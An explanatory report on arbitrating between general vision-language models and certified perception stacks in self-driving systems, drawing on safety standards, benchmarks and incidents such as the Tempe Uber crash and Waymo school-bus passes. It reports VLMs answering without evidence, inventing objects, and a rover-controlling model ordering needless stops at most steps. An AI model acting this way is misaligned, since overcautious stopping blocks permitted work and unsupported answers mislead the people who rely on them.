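# Should a General-Purpose Reasoning Model Be Allowed to Override a Specialised Perception Stack?

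## What is a specialised perception stack, and what would it mean to override it?

A perception stack is the set of sensors and software that a machine uses to turn raw signals into a list of objects, their positions and the free space around them. In a medical device, the output is instead a clinical measurement, such as a heart rate or a glucose level. Engineers build a stack for one job and test it on that job, often under a safety standard. Developers of cars, robots and medical devices now also add general models, which are broadly trained language or vision-language models that can reason about what a scene means. The general model and the stack sometimes disagree. One component overrides another when its output replaces, cancels or changes what the other's output would have caused. The general model, or the system around it, defers when it leaves the specialised component's output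 in force.

Two imagined cases help to distinguish the terms. In the first, a plastic bag drifts across a motorway and the stack reports an obstacle, so the car brakes hard for something it could safely drive through. In the second, a vehicle is burning at the roadside. The stack reports the empty lane next to it as free, and the car starts to drive past the flames.

### From raw signals to a planned path

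*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a conventional self-driving system into five modules: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras capture colour and texture. Lidar measures distance with laser light and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures range and speed, and keeps working in bad weather.

*A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (Malvezzi, Pestarino et al., 2026) describes the software that a driverless race car uses to detect other vehicles with seven cameras, three lidars and four radars. Each type of sensor has its own detector. One neural network draws a rectangle around every vehicle in the camera images. A second network turns the lidar points into boxes, each with a position, a size and a heading. For radar, a simple filter groups points that are close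 together and move at similar speeds. Each detector takes less than ten milliseconds on average.

The software then fuses the detections, pairing those from nearly the same moment. To find the distance to the object in a camera rectangle, it projects the lidar points into the image and takes the most common distance among those that land inside the rectangle. Radar adds the speed at which the object approaches or recedes.

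A tracker then links detections over time, so that a car in one frame and the same car in the next count as one object with one velocity. It predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions and corrects its estimates. A detection that matches nothing starts a new object, but the system does not act on that object until about three to five detections have confirmed it. This rule filters out flickers and false alarms but delays the response. In one test, the race car approached a stationary car on the track at nearly 60 metres per second. The system first detected the stationary car at about 80 metres and confirmed it 150 milliseconds later, at 69 metres. At 57 metres, only one second remained before impact.

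The planner receives the tracked objects, but not the image. It predicts where the objects will be over the next few seconds and chooses a path that keeps clear of them. Kapse points out that object detectors typically pass on only a box and a class label and drop the rest of the scene. In Autoware and Apollo, two widely used open-source driving systems, the perception module sends on an object's position, size and orientation, according to *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025). So the plastic bag reaches the planner as a box of a certain size moving at a certain speed, with no record that it weighs a few grams. The burning vehicle reaches it as a stationary vehicle with a free lane beside it, with no record of the fire.

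Cases like the bag have occurred on real roads. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes a driverless shuttle whose cameras and lidar detected steam from a roadside heating system. The shuttle treated the steam as an obstacle and waited for it to clear. *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding* (2024) reports that a self-driving car in Seoul stopped suddenly because its lidar software mistook roadside bushes for vehicles changing lanes.

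### What certification covers

The makers of a safety-certified component develop it to meet a functional-safety standard for a stated function and conditions, and assessors check it against that standard. Certification does not guarantee that the component's output is correct.

For road vehicles the main standard is ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), which the International Organization for Standardization adapted from IEC 61508, a generic standard for electronic safety systems. It covers malfunctions, such as a broken circuit or a software bug that makes the electronics depart from their intended behaviour. Developers first list hazardous events and rate each one for the severity of the injuries (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avert the harm (C0 to C3). Together the ratings determine an automotive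 safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least stringent, to D. Events below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the table that converts ratings into levels. When none of the three ratings is zero, their sum determines the level. A sum of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM. They give unintended airbag deployment as an example of D and failed brake lights as an example of B. Design and testing requirements become stricter as the level rises.

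ISO 26262 doesn't address the plastic bag problem because it "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" (ISO, 2022), and a stack that brakes for a bag may be working exactly as its engineers built it. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of harm, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are either performance limits or gaps in the specification. ISO gives the example of an automatic braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. Braking for the bag reflects the same type of performance limit. The burning vehicle case looks more like a gap in the specification, if nobody specified that an empty lane beside a fire is unusable.

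Both standards have a supplement for AI components, ISO/PAS 8800. The nearest counterpart to ISO 26262 for machinery is ISO 13849, which grades the safety-related parts of control systems from performance level a to e. The nearest for medical devices is IEC 62304, which sorts software into safety classes A to C by the harm a failure could cause.

A stack described as "certified" may also be only partly certified. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a driver-assistance feature that lets people take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature switches on where the driver still needs to steer. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM, which means it was given no integrity level. The ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard that could cause severe injuries.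 They add that low-level perception in driver-assistance systems often relies on QM components. Anyone who wants the certified part's output to be final therefore needs to know which part is certified and what it is certified to do.

### Where a general model can sit

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output movements or trajectories. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of a VLA as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* consists of camera images, perhaps lidar points, an instruction in words, and the car's own speed and steering. The VLM, *F*, condenses these into an internal representation. An added part, *H*, turns that representation into an action *a*, such as a series of points for the car to pass through, or direct commands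 for steering, throttle and brake.

A general model can run beside the stack, analyse the same scene and send its own signal. *Vision and Language* (Greer, Keskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example built with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The software compares each camera frame with a phrase such as "hazard on the road" and another such as "normal driving scene", and raises a flag when the first score exceeds the second by a set margin. Its advantage is that it needs no list of known objects, whereas conventional stacks recognise only the classes their engineers defined in advance. Such a flag could catch the fire but wouldn't help with the bag, because it can only raise an alarm.

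Alternatively, the model can sit above the stack, in what Hu and colleagues call a dual system. A slow VLM produces a judgement or an intention ("stop before the burning vehicle"), and a fast conventional planner turns it into a trajectory. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the robotaxi company Waymo, also uses a burning vehicle as an example of what a VLM can contribute.

The third place is inside the stack, where the model takes over part of its work. It might classify the objects that lidar has found, or plan the path while a conventional obstacle detector still runs as a check. In the most extreme case, one learned network does everything from sensor data to steering. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). With a single network and no independent check, there is nothing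 left to override. Disagreements that would have appeared between two components now occur inside one, where engineers have a much harder time finding them.

### Four kinds of override

The general model can override the perception stack by adding a hazard, which makes the machine more cautious, or by dismissing one, which makes it less cautious. If the model flags a fire, the car stops although the lane is free. If it classifies an obstacle as a plastic bag, the car does not brake.

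Relabelling an object changes its label but not its recorded position. The effect depends entirely on what the planner does with the new label. If the planner has a rule that lets it drive over plastic bags, changing "unknown obstacle" to "plastic bag" has the same effect as dismissing the obstacle. Changing "stationary vehicle" to "burning vehicle" adds a hazard if the planner has a rule for burning vehicles. Otherwise, the car drives as it would have with the old label.

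When the general model replaces the trajectory, it bypasses the object list and supplies the path itself. For the bag, that path might continue straight at constant speed. For the fire, it might stop a hundred metres short or make a U-turn. A path that swings wide of the flames into the oncoming lane is more cautious about the fire but less cautious about traffic. A rule that lets the model add hazards but never dismiss them therefore does not by itself determine whether to allow that path.

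### Advice, veto and replacement

How much the general model can do also depends on the authority the arbitration rule gives it. This rule, which may be fixed or learned, determines which component's output the machine uses when components disagree. It can give the general model one of three levels of authority.

When the general model only advises, its output is one of several inputs, and the planner can disregard it. The message "probably a plastic bag" might lower the weight the planner gives the obstacle, but the car may still brake. A warning about the fire might lead the planner to choose a detour over the lane past it.

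With a veto, the model can block an output but cannot replace it. The effect depends on what it blocks. If it vetoes the path past the burning vehicle, the car falls back on a response its designers chose beforehand, usually slowing down or stopping. If it vetoes the detection of the bag, the bag disappears from the list of obstacles and the car carries on at full speed. A safety engineer would want far stronger evidence to allow the second kind of veto.

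With replacement, the general model's output takes effect directly, so the car follows the model's path over the bag or away from the fire. Replacement can also run in the other direction. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, describe an arrangement in which an advanced but untrusted controller, possibly a learned one, runs the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave safe limits. A simpler, verified controller then takes over as a trusted fallback that can keep the machine safe.

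### Wrongful and missed overrides

A wrongful override occurs when the general model overrides a component that was right. For example, the stack reports an obstacle, and the general model overrides it after classifying the obstacle as a plastic bag, but it is a rock. A missed override occurs when the general model fails to override a component that was wrong, as when the car brakes hard for an obstacle that really is a bag, or drives past the fire because nothing flagged it. The stack accurately reported a free lane in the fire case, so for this to be a missed override, a component has to count as wrong whenever acting on its output would be wrong. If only inaccurate output counted as wrong, the fire would never call for an override.

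General models both miss objects and invent ones that aren't there. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime street images. All three made both kinds of error, and missed many more objects than they invented. These models are old by now and their error rates are a poor guide to current ones, but both kinds of error matter for any model that can influence the stack's output.

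Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other because an override usually depends on a threshold. Suppose a stack reports 1,000 obstacles, of which 950 are solid and 50 are plastic bags, and a general model scores how likely each one is to be harmless. If the system dismisses everything that scores above 0.9, it might dismiss 40 of the bags and 3 of the solid objects, which makes 3 wrongful overrides and 10 missed ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 might reduce the wrongful overrides to zero but increase the missed ones to 30. Some rocks look like bags, so no threshold eliminates both errors. A better model or a second look from closer up can reduce both, though the second look leaves the car less distance to brake.

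Somebody therefore has to decide how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other. Greer and colleagues chose the threshold for their hazard flag by trying many values and keeping the one with the best combined score. The score is 1 − √(((1 − *p*)² + (1 − *n*)²) / 2), where *p* measures how well the flag matched the stretches of video that contained a hazard, and *n* measures how well the absence of a flag matched the stretches that did not. The formula weights *p* and *n* equally, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but on the road the two errors rarely do equal harm. *HazardNet* (2023) points out that even the seemingly safe error, braking hard for debris that is not there, can cause a severe crash on a motorway.

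## What does each kind of system see that the other misses?

How often a general model would wrongly override a specialised stack depends on what each can detect that the other cannot. Several groups measured these differences in 2026. The best general models now find more of the objects in a picture than some specialised detectors, and they recognise situations that no detector has a label for. They are still poor at judging distance, and they sometimes give an answer when the picture contains no basis for one.

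### Rain, glare and overturned trucks

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models on PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 road images chosen as likely to expose the performance limits that ISO 21448 covers. Some images show real rain, snow or bad light, some have synthetic degradation such as artificial glare, and some contain odd objects such as an overturned truck. The general models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and ByteDance's Doubao. Each had to identify objects from eleven classes and give coordinates for a box around each one. For comparison, the team also tested two specialised detectors: YOLOv5, an older design that industry uses widely, and the newer RT-DETRv4.

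A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because a box of the right size can be a third of its width too far to one side and still pass. At 0.95, it must be off by less than 3% of its width. Recall is the share of real objects that a system finds, and precision is the share of its reported objects that are real. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two in one score between 0 and 1.

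At the lenient threshold, Gemini 3 came first with an mAP of 0.695. On the images taken in real bad weather and poor light, it scored 0.717 against 0.422 for YOLOv5, and the leading general models beat YOLOv5 in recall by over 25%. Part of that gap probably reflects YOLOv5's age, since RT-DETRv4 came close to the general models on the same images. Overall, RT-DETRv4 also placed its boxes slightly more tightly than Gemini 3. On the synthetic degradations, YOLOv5 had a higher mAP than any of the general models, though Doubao missed fewer objects than YOLOv5 did.

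Zhou and colleagues also helped the general models by drawing a ruler with numbered ticks along the top and left edges of every image, so the models could read off coordinates. When they removed the ticks, Gemini 3's mAP fell from 0.695 to 0.525 and RT-DETRv4 took the lead on every measure. The trucks and pedestrians were as visible as before, so at least part of the models' difficulty was in converting positions in the image into coordinates. The general models were also slow, with the quickest taking about five seconds per image and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 taking more than fifty.

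### How newer models compare

In September 2026, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, with newer models and 55 benchmarks. The table shows some of their results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beside those of the best specialised model they found for each task.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in an image (higher is better) | 89.1 | 78.4 |
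| Finding objects in 3D from an image (higher is better) | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Outlining objects through a video (higher is better) | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a scene in 3D (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

Some general models can now put a box around an object as well as a specialised one can, at least at the lenient threshold this test used. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max also beat the specialised model, with 87.0. But general models vary widely in this skill, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored only 31.1. The images showed densely packed objects, and the specialised model, Rex-Omni, is a small VLM trained for detection, so the result does not transfer directly to a car's detector.

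Astra's higher recall came with lower precision in *GroundingPI* (2026). At the lenient threshold, Astra found 65% of the objects and GroundingDINO, a specialised detector from 2024, found 32%. But 87% of GroundingDINO's boxes were correct, against 66% of Astra's. At the 0.95 threshold, GroundingDINO was slightly ahead, though both did very badly. A general model with this profile would be useful for pointing out objects the detector had missed, but riskier to rely on for deciding whether something the detector had reported was really there.

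### How far away is it?

A planner needs an object's position on the road, which a box in an image does not give. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 VLMs on finding household and industrial objects from a description, once as a rectangle in the image and once as a box in three-dimensional space. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 72.6% in 2D and 12.4% in 3D, although the 3D test accepted much looser overlaps. The models usually centred the 3D box on the right object but often got its distance wrong by more than the object's size.

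Models still place boxes imprecisely when they can look around first. In *SpatialScout-V2* (2026), models explored real 3D scenes before placing their boxes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, placed boxes that at least touched the target in 66% of cases, but their IoU was above 0.5 in only 18% of cases and above 0.9 in 0.19%.

The geometry of a camera explains much of this. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* has a height of *h* = *fH*/*Z* pixels in the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. We know *f* and can measure *h*, but one equation isn't enough to find both *H* and *Z*. If *f* is 1,000, an object 30 pixels tall could be a 30-centimetre bag 10 metres away or a car 1.5 metres tall at 50 metres. To choose between them, the model has to know the object's real size, and if it overestimates the size by 20%, it will overestimate the distance by 20% too. Hodan and colleagues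 identify this as by far the main source of error.

A specialised detector that works from a single image is subject to the same equation, which may be why the two scores for 3D detection in the table are so similar and low. Much of a car's advantage in judging distance therefore comes from its lidar and radar, whereas general models learn mostly from pictures and text. There is still little research on combining VLMs with lidar, according to *ALOOD* (2026), which uses language to help a lidar detector recognise objects outside its usual classes. Engineers can work around this gap by having detectors supply the candidate positions and a VLM choose among them, as in *VeriFuse* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

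Even with the same picture, though, software built for measurement can judge distance far more accurately than a VLM. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) showed six small VLMs a simulated motorway from above, with a ten-metre ruler drawn in, and asked about the gap to the vehicle ahead. A simple program that measured the gap from the pixels was off by 9 centimetres on average, while the VLMs were off by 6 to 54 metres.

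Two of these models were nevertheless fairly good at telling whether the vehicle ahead was dangerously close. When the team combined their votes on each image and its mirror image, the pair reached a balanced accuracy of 95% (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe frames). A model that can't measure a gap may still be able to tell that it's too small. The test used small models and drawn roads, which is very different from using a frontier model on a real motorway, but the result fits the others. A general model's judgement that a vehicle is too close therefore deserves more weight than its estimate of the distance in metres.

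### What a fixed list of classes leaves out

A conventional detector scores each object against every class on its list and reports the highest-scoring class if that score is high enough. The list in the PeSOTIF test is typical: car, bus, truck, train, bicycle, motorcycle, person, rider, traffic sign, traffic light and traffic cone. It doesn't include smoke, a fallen tree or a fire hose across the road. A camera detector may give one of these the closest label on the list, or report nothing. Lidar may still detect a solid object without identifying it.

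Engineers can add classes, and detectors such as GroundingDINO accept written descriptions instead of a fixed list. This helps with objects, but less when the danger lies in how ordinary things relate to each other. Greer and colleagues mention a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb and an emergency vehicle stopped in an unusual place. A detector can label both correctly, as "person" and "vehicle", and still leave out the reason to slow down.

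General models do better here because they have learned from huge numbers of images and text about them. People who describe a picture tend to mention the accident and the fire engine, but rarely that the fire engine is 43 metres away, which probably contributes to the models' weakness at judging distance.

Rasheed and colleagues found that Astra scored 80.8 on questions about driving scenes, compared with 73.1 for the earlier models they used as a reference and 88.1 for humans. This suggests that the best general models understand much of what is happening on a road, but less than people do.

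### Answers without evidence

A VLM writes its answer piece by piece, each chosen to fit both the image and the words so far. When the image is unclear, the answer depends more on those words and the model's general knowledge. If someone asks what the cyclist at the junction is doing, the model may describe a plausible cyclist whether or not there is one. It can report an object with no signal behind it, whereas the lidar software in Seoul that mistook bushes for vehicles was at least responding to something solid that had reflected the laser.

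Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured how often models answer without enough evidence. They asked each driving question twice, once with all the camera views needed and once with something essential missing, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. Models were supposed to decline the incomplete version, but five open models answered it anyway in 30% to 71% of cases. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 83% of the questions about motion right when it had the evidence, but it also declined the incomplete version in only about 1% of the pairs.

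After Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on such pairs, both answered without evidence in under 2% of cases and got more of the answerable questions right. The test questions were of the same types as the training questions, so it is unclear whether the models would also decline to answer in situations that nobody had thought to include in the training.

A model that stops for hazards it has invented can appear cautious. In another experiment by de Curtò and colleagues, the VLM Gemma 4 gave high-level commands to a simulated rover. When it received a blank grey image in place of the camera view, it ordered a stop at all 5,000 steps. Stopping is a sensible response to a dead camera, but the model also ordered a stop at 82% of steps when the camera worked. The rover reached its goal in 8 of 25 runs, compared with 23 of 25 when the conventional controller drove without the VLM.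 Collision counts alone would not have revealed this problem, since the rover never hit anything under either arrangement because its conventional controller had the obstacles' locations.

Frontier systems still invent things too, at least when they generate images. Rasheed and colleagues had Astra, paired with an image generator, brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The new image showed five pins where the original had four, and added pins to an empty lane. The error came from redrawing a picture rather than listing its contents, but it would matter for any machine that uses a generative model to clean up dark or foggy images before looking for obstacles.

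### Three ways of using language in a car

Greer and colleagues tried out language at three points in a driving system, with very different results.

They tested their CLIP hazard flag on about 200 dashcam videos of unexpected hazards and a similar amount of ordinary driving. A score of 1 would mean that the flag was up exactly when the hazard was present. The flag scored 0.67 for low visibility, 0.53 for animals, 0.23 for debris and 0.04 for emergency scenes. CLIP shrinks each image before processing it, which may erase small debris. It also looks at one frame at a time, so it can't tell a flashing light from a steady one. Wording also affected the scores. For roadworks, replacing "road work ahead" and its contrasting phrase with another reasonable pair cut the combined score by almost half.

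Flagging a video whenever any of the seven hazard categories crossed its threshold caught 96% of the hazard videos, but it also flagged 66% of the ordinary ones. Also requiring a match with a general "hazard" phrase lowered the share of hazard videos caught to 92%, and a car that braked at every flag would still brake unnecessarily in three out of ten ordinary videos. The thresholds were tuned on the labelled videos, so the flag would probably do worse on new ones. CLIP dates from 2021, so these numbers are better read as a measure of what a flag that needs very little compute can do than as a limit on current models.

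When Greer and colleagues gave a planner a general model's internal representation of the scene, its plans got worse. They took embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an image, from CLIP and the vision model DINOv2, and added them to the inputs of a planner that already used camera images. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres over three seconds, and from 3.35 to 4.34 metres over five. A score based on expert ratings of possible paths fell from 7.34 to 6.79. It fell in every reported category, including debris and construction zones, where understanding the scene ought to have helped most. Greer and colleagues suggest that an embedding of the whole scene captures its general content but loses the positions a planner needs. They tried only this direct method, so a more selective one might work.

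Instructions in plain language had a more mixed effect. The team gave OpenEMMA, an open-source planner built around a multimodal model, short directions that a passenger might give a driver, such as to stop at the kerb before the crossing. Without them, very large errors in a few plans raised the average error above 6,000 metres. With them, the average fell to 79 metres. But after the team removed about twenty extreme scenes, the average error was 2.88 metres without instructions and 2.93 with them. Only the best-performing instructions helped, reducing the error by 5%.

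That experiment is weaker evidence for general models than it may seem. Annotators wrote the directions to match what the human driver had done, so each direction contained part of the answer. The absurd plans also came from a general model that was planning the path itself, with no conventional planner to reject them. The experiment supports the idea that a correct sentence about what to do can prevent a terrible plan, but it doesn't show whether a VLM would write that sentence.

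### The robotaxi that drove into the smoke

On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. According to Zoox's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had yet closed it off with cones. The empty car entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator, and first responders put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

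NHTSA received the first filing on 8 July. The recall covered 105 vehicles, all running software that Zoox had released since 23 April. Zoox said the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke ...". Until a fix was ready, it strengthened its operational measures for keeping cars away from active fires. The cars could already detect and respond to heavy smoke to some degree, and on 15 July Zoox released updated software to every affected vehicle on public roads to improve that ability.

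Zoox said it had found no other event of this kind in its fleet, but other robotaxis have made similar mistakes. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to companies in the industry that the agency had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes.

The filing gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the Zoox car failed to detect the smoke or detected it but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. Either way, it made the opposite mistake to the shuttle that waited for harmless steam to clear. A stack will keep blocking traffic if it treats every cloud as solid and will eventually drive into a fire if it ignores clouds, so it has to work out where the cloud is coming from.

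A general model could in principle do that by connecting the smoke with flames, hoses and fire engines. The results for the CLIP flag suggest that a lightweight version might have detected the poor visibility without recognising the emergency. A current frontier model would probably recognise more, but it would have to do so before the car reached the smoke. Zoox's remedy, as the company describes it, improves the response to one sign of danger, so it would help less at a fire scene where the smoke had cleared but hoses still lay across the road.

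## What has happened when a cautious system was overruled?

In Tempe in 2018, in Austin in 2026 and over Überlingen in 2002, one part of a system responded correctly to a danger, or would have, but something else overruled it. In Tempe it was overruled by conventional driving software, and in Austin and Überlingen by people. Because none of the cases involved a language model, we can't use them to estimate how often a general model would be wrong, but they do show how a correct response can be overruled and which checks might have prevented that.

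### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

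The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
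| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Next lane or stationary, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Braking suppressed |
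| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alarm and gradual slowdown |

The software's error was in predicting where she would go. Whenever an object's label changed, the software dropped the object's earlier positions, so it had no movement to extrapolate from. It assumed that unknown objects would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after tracking her continuously as a pedestrian. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and did not predict that any of them would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

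Anyone who lets a general model relabel objects should find out whether the tracker behind it also discards their past positions.

Once the software had placed the woman in the car's path, it held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The company defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, a feature called action suppression held back the brakes for that second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the second began. The delay was Uber's answer to the plastic bag problem. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

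If the hazard was still there a second later, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and start slowing the car gently. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

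Even without the delay, the car would still have hit her, though more slowly. Its deceleration was limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo had come from the factory with City Safety, a system that warns the driver and brakes automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was partly because both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. They also said the car's brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it a braking command. The companies dealt with this lack of an arbitration rule by giving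 Uber's experimental system sole control of the brakes.

Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

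In Volvo's simulation, City Safety braked only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software had recognised the emergency. Its advantage therefore came more from braking at once, whether or not braking could still prevent the crash, than from recognising the danger sooner.

Caution was overruled twice in the Tempe crash. Before the trip, Uber's design had disabled City Safety, which would probably have braked. During the trip, action suppression overruled the software's own finding that a collision was imminent. The crash isn't a clean example of an uncertified component overruling a certified one, though, because City Safety was an ordinary production feature and the United States had no mandatory safety standard for automatic braking at the time.

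The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. However, Uber was relying on the operator to notice when the automated system failed, and the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at this as failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

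The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response may be reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to produce false alarms. It objected that Uber had combined this with a policy of not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, and had disabled City Safety without replacing all of its functions.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, City Safety stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority when. It had also removed action suppression and raised the limit on braking jerk (the rate at which deceleration increases) to 20 m/s³, which allows the car to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this is only weak evidence of what would happen at the speed of the crash.

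None of these problems depended on the kind of software in control. A company that puts a general model in control of a car with factory-fitted automatic braking will also have two sources of braking commands and be tempted to switch off the one that keeps braking unnecessarily.

### Austin, January 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, so approaching drivers had to stop and wait. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

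Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The stationary robotaxi sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No" after a fourth car had passed. The robotaxi then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

In this case, a person dismissed a hazard that the car had already responded to correctly. The car was standing still in daylight and clear weather, so waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, which suggests that the agent was not formally in command of the car, but the agent's answer appears to have determined what the car did. The preliminary report does not explain how the software weighed that answer, what the agent could see, or whether the passing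 cars influenced the software or the agent.

The wording of the question can't have helped, because "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't make them out. The NTSB's account mentions no further check before the car moved off. Waymo could, for example, have required a second agent to agree, or kept the car stationary while its cameras detected flashing red lights.

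### The recall and what followed

Earlier, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, which led to a federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

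On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo said it had finished installing the update in November, so the car on East Oltorf Street had presumably received it.

The violations continued, and by January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

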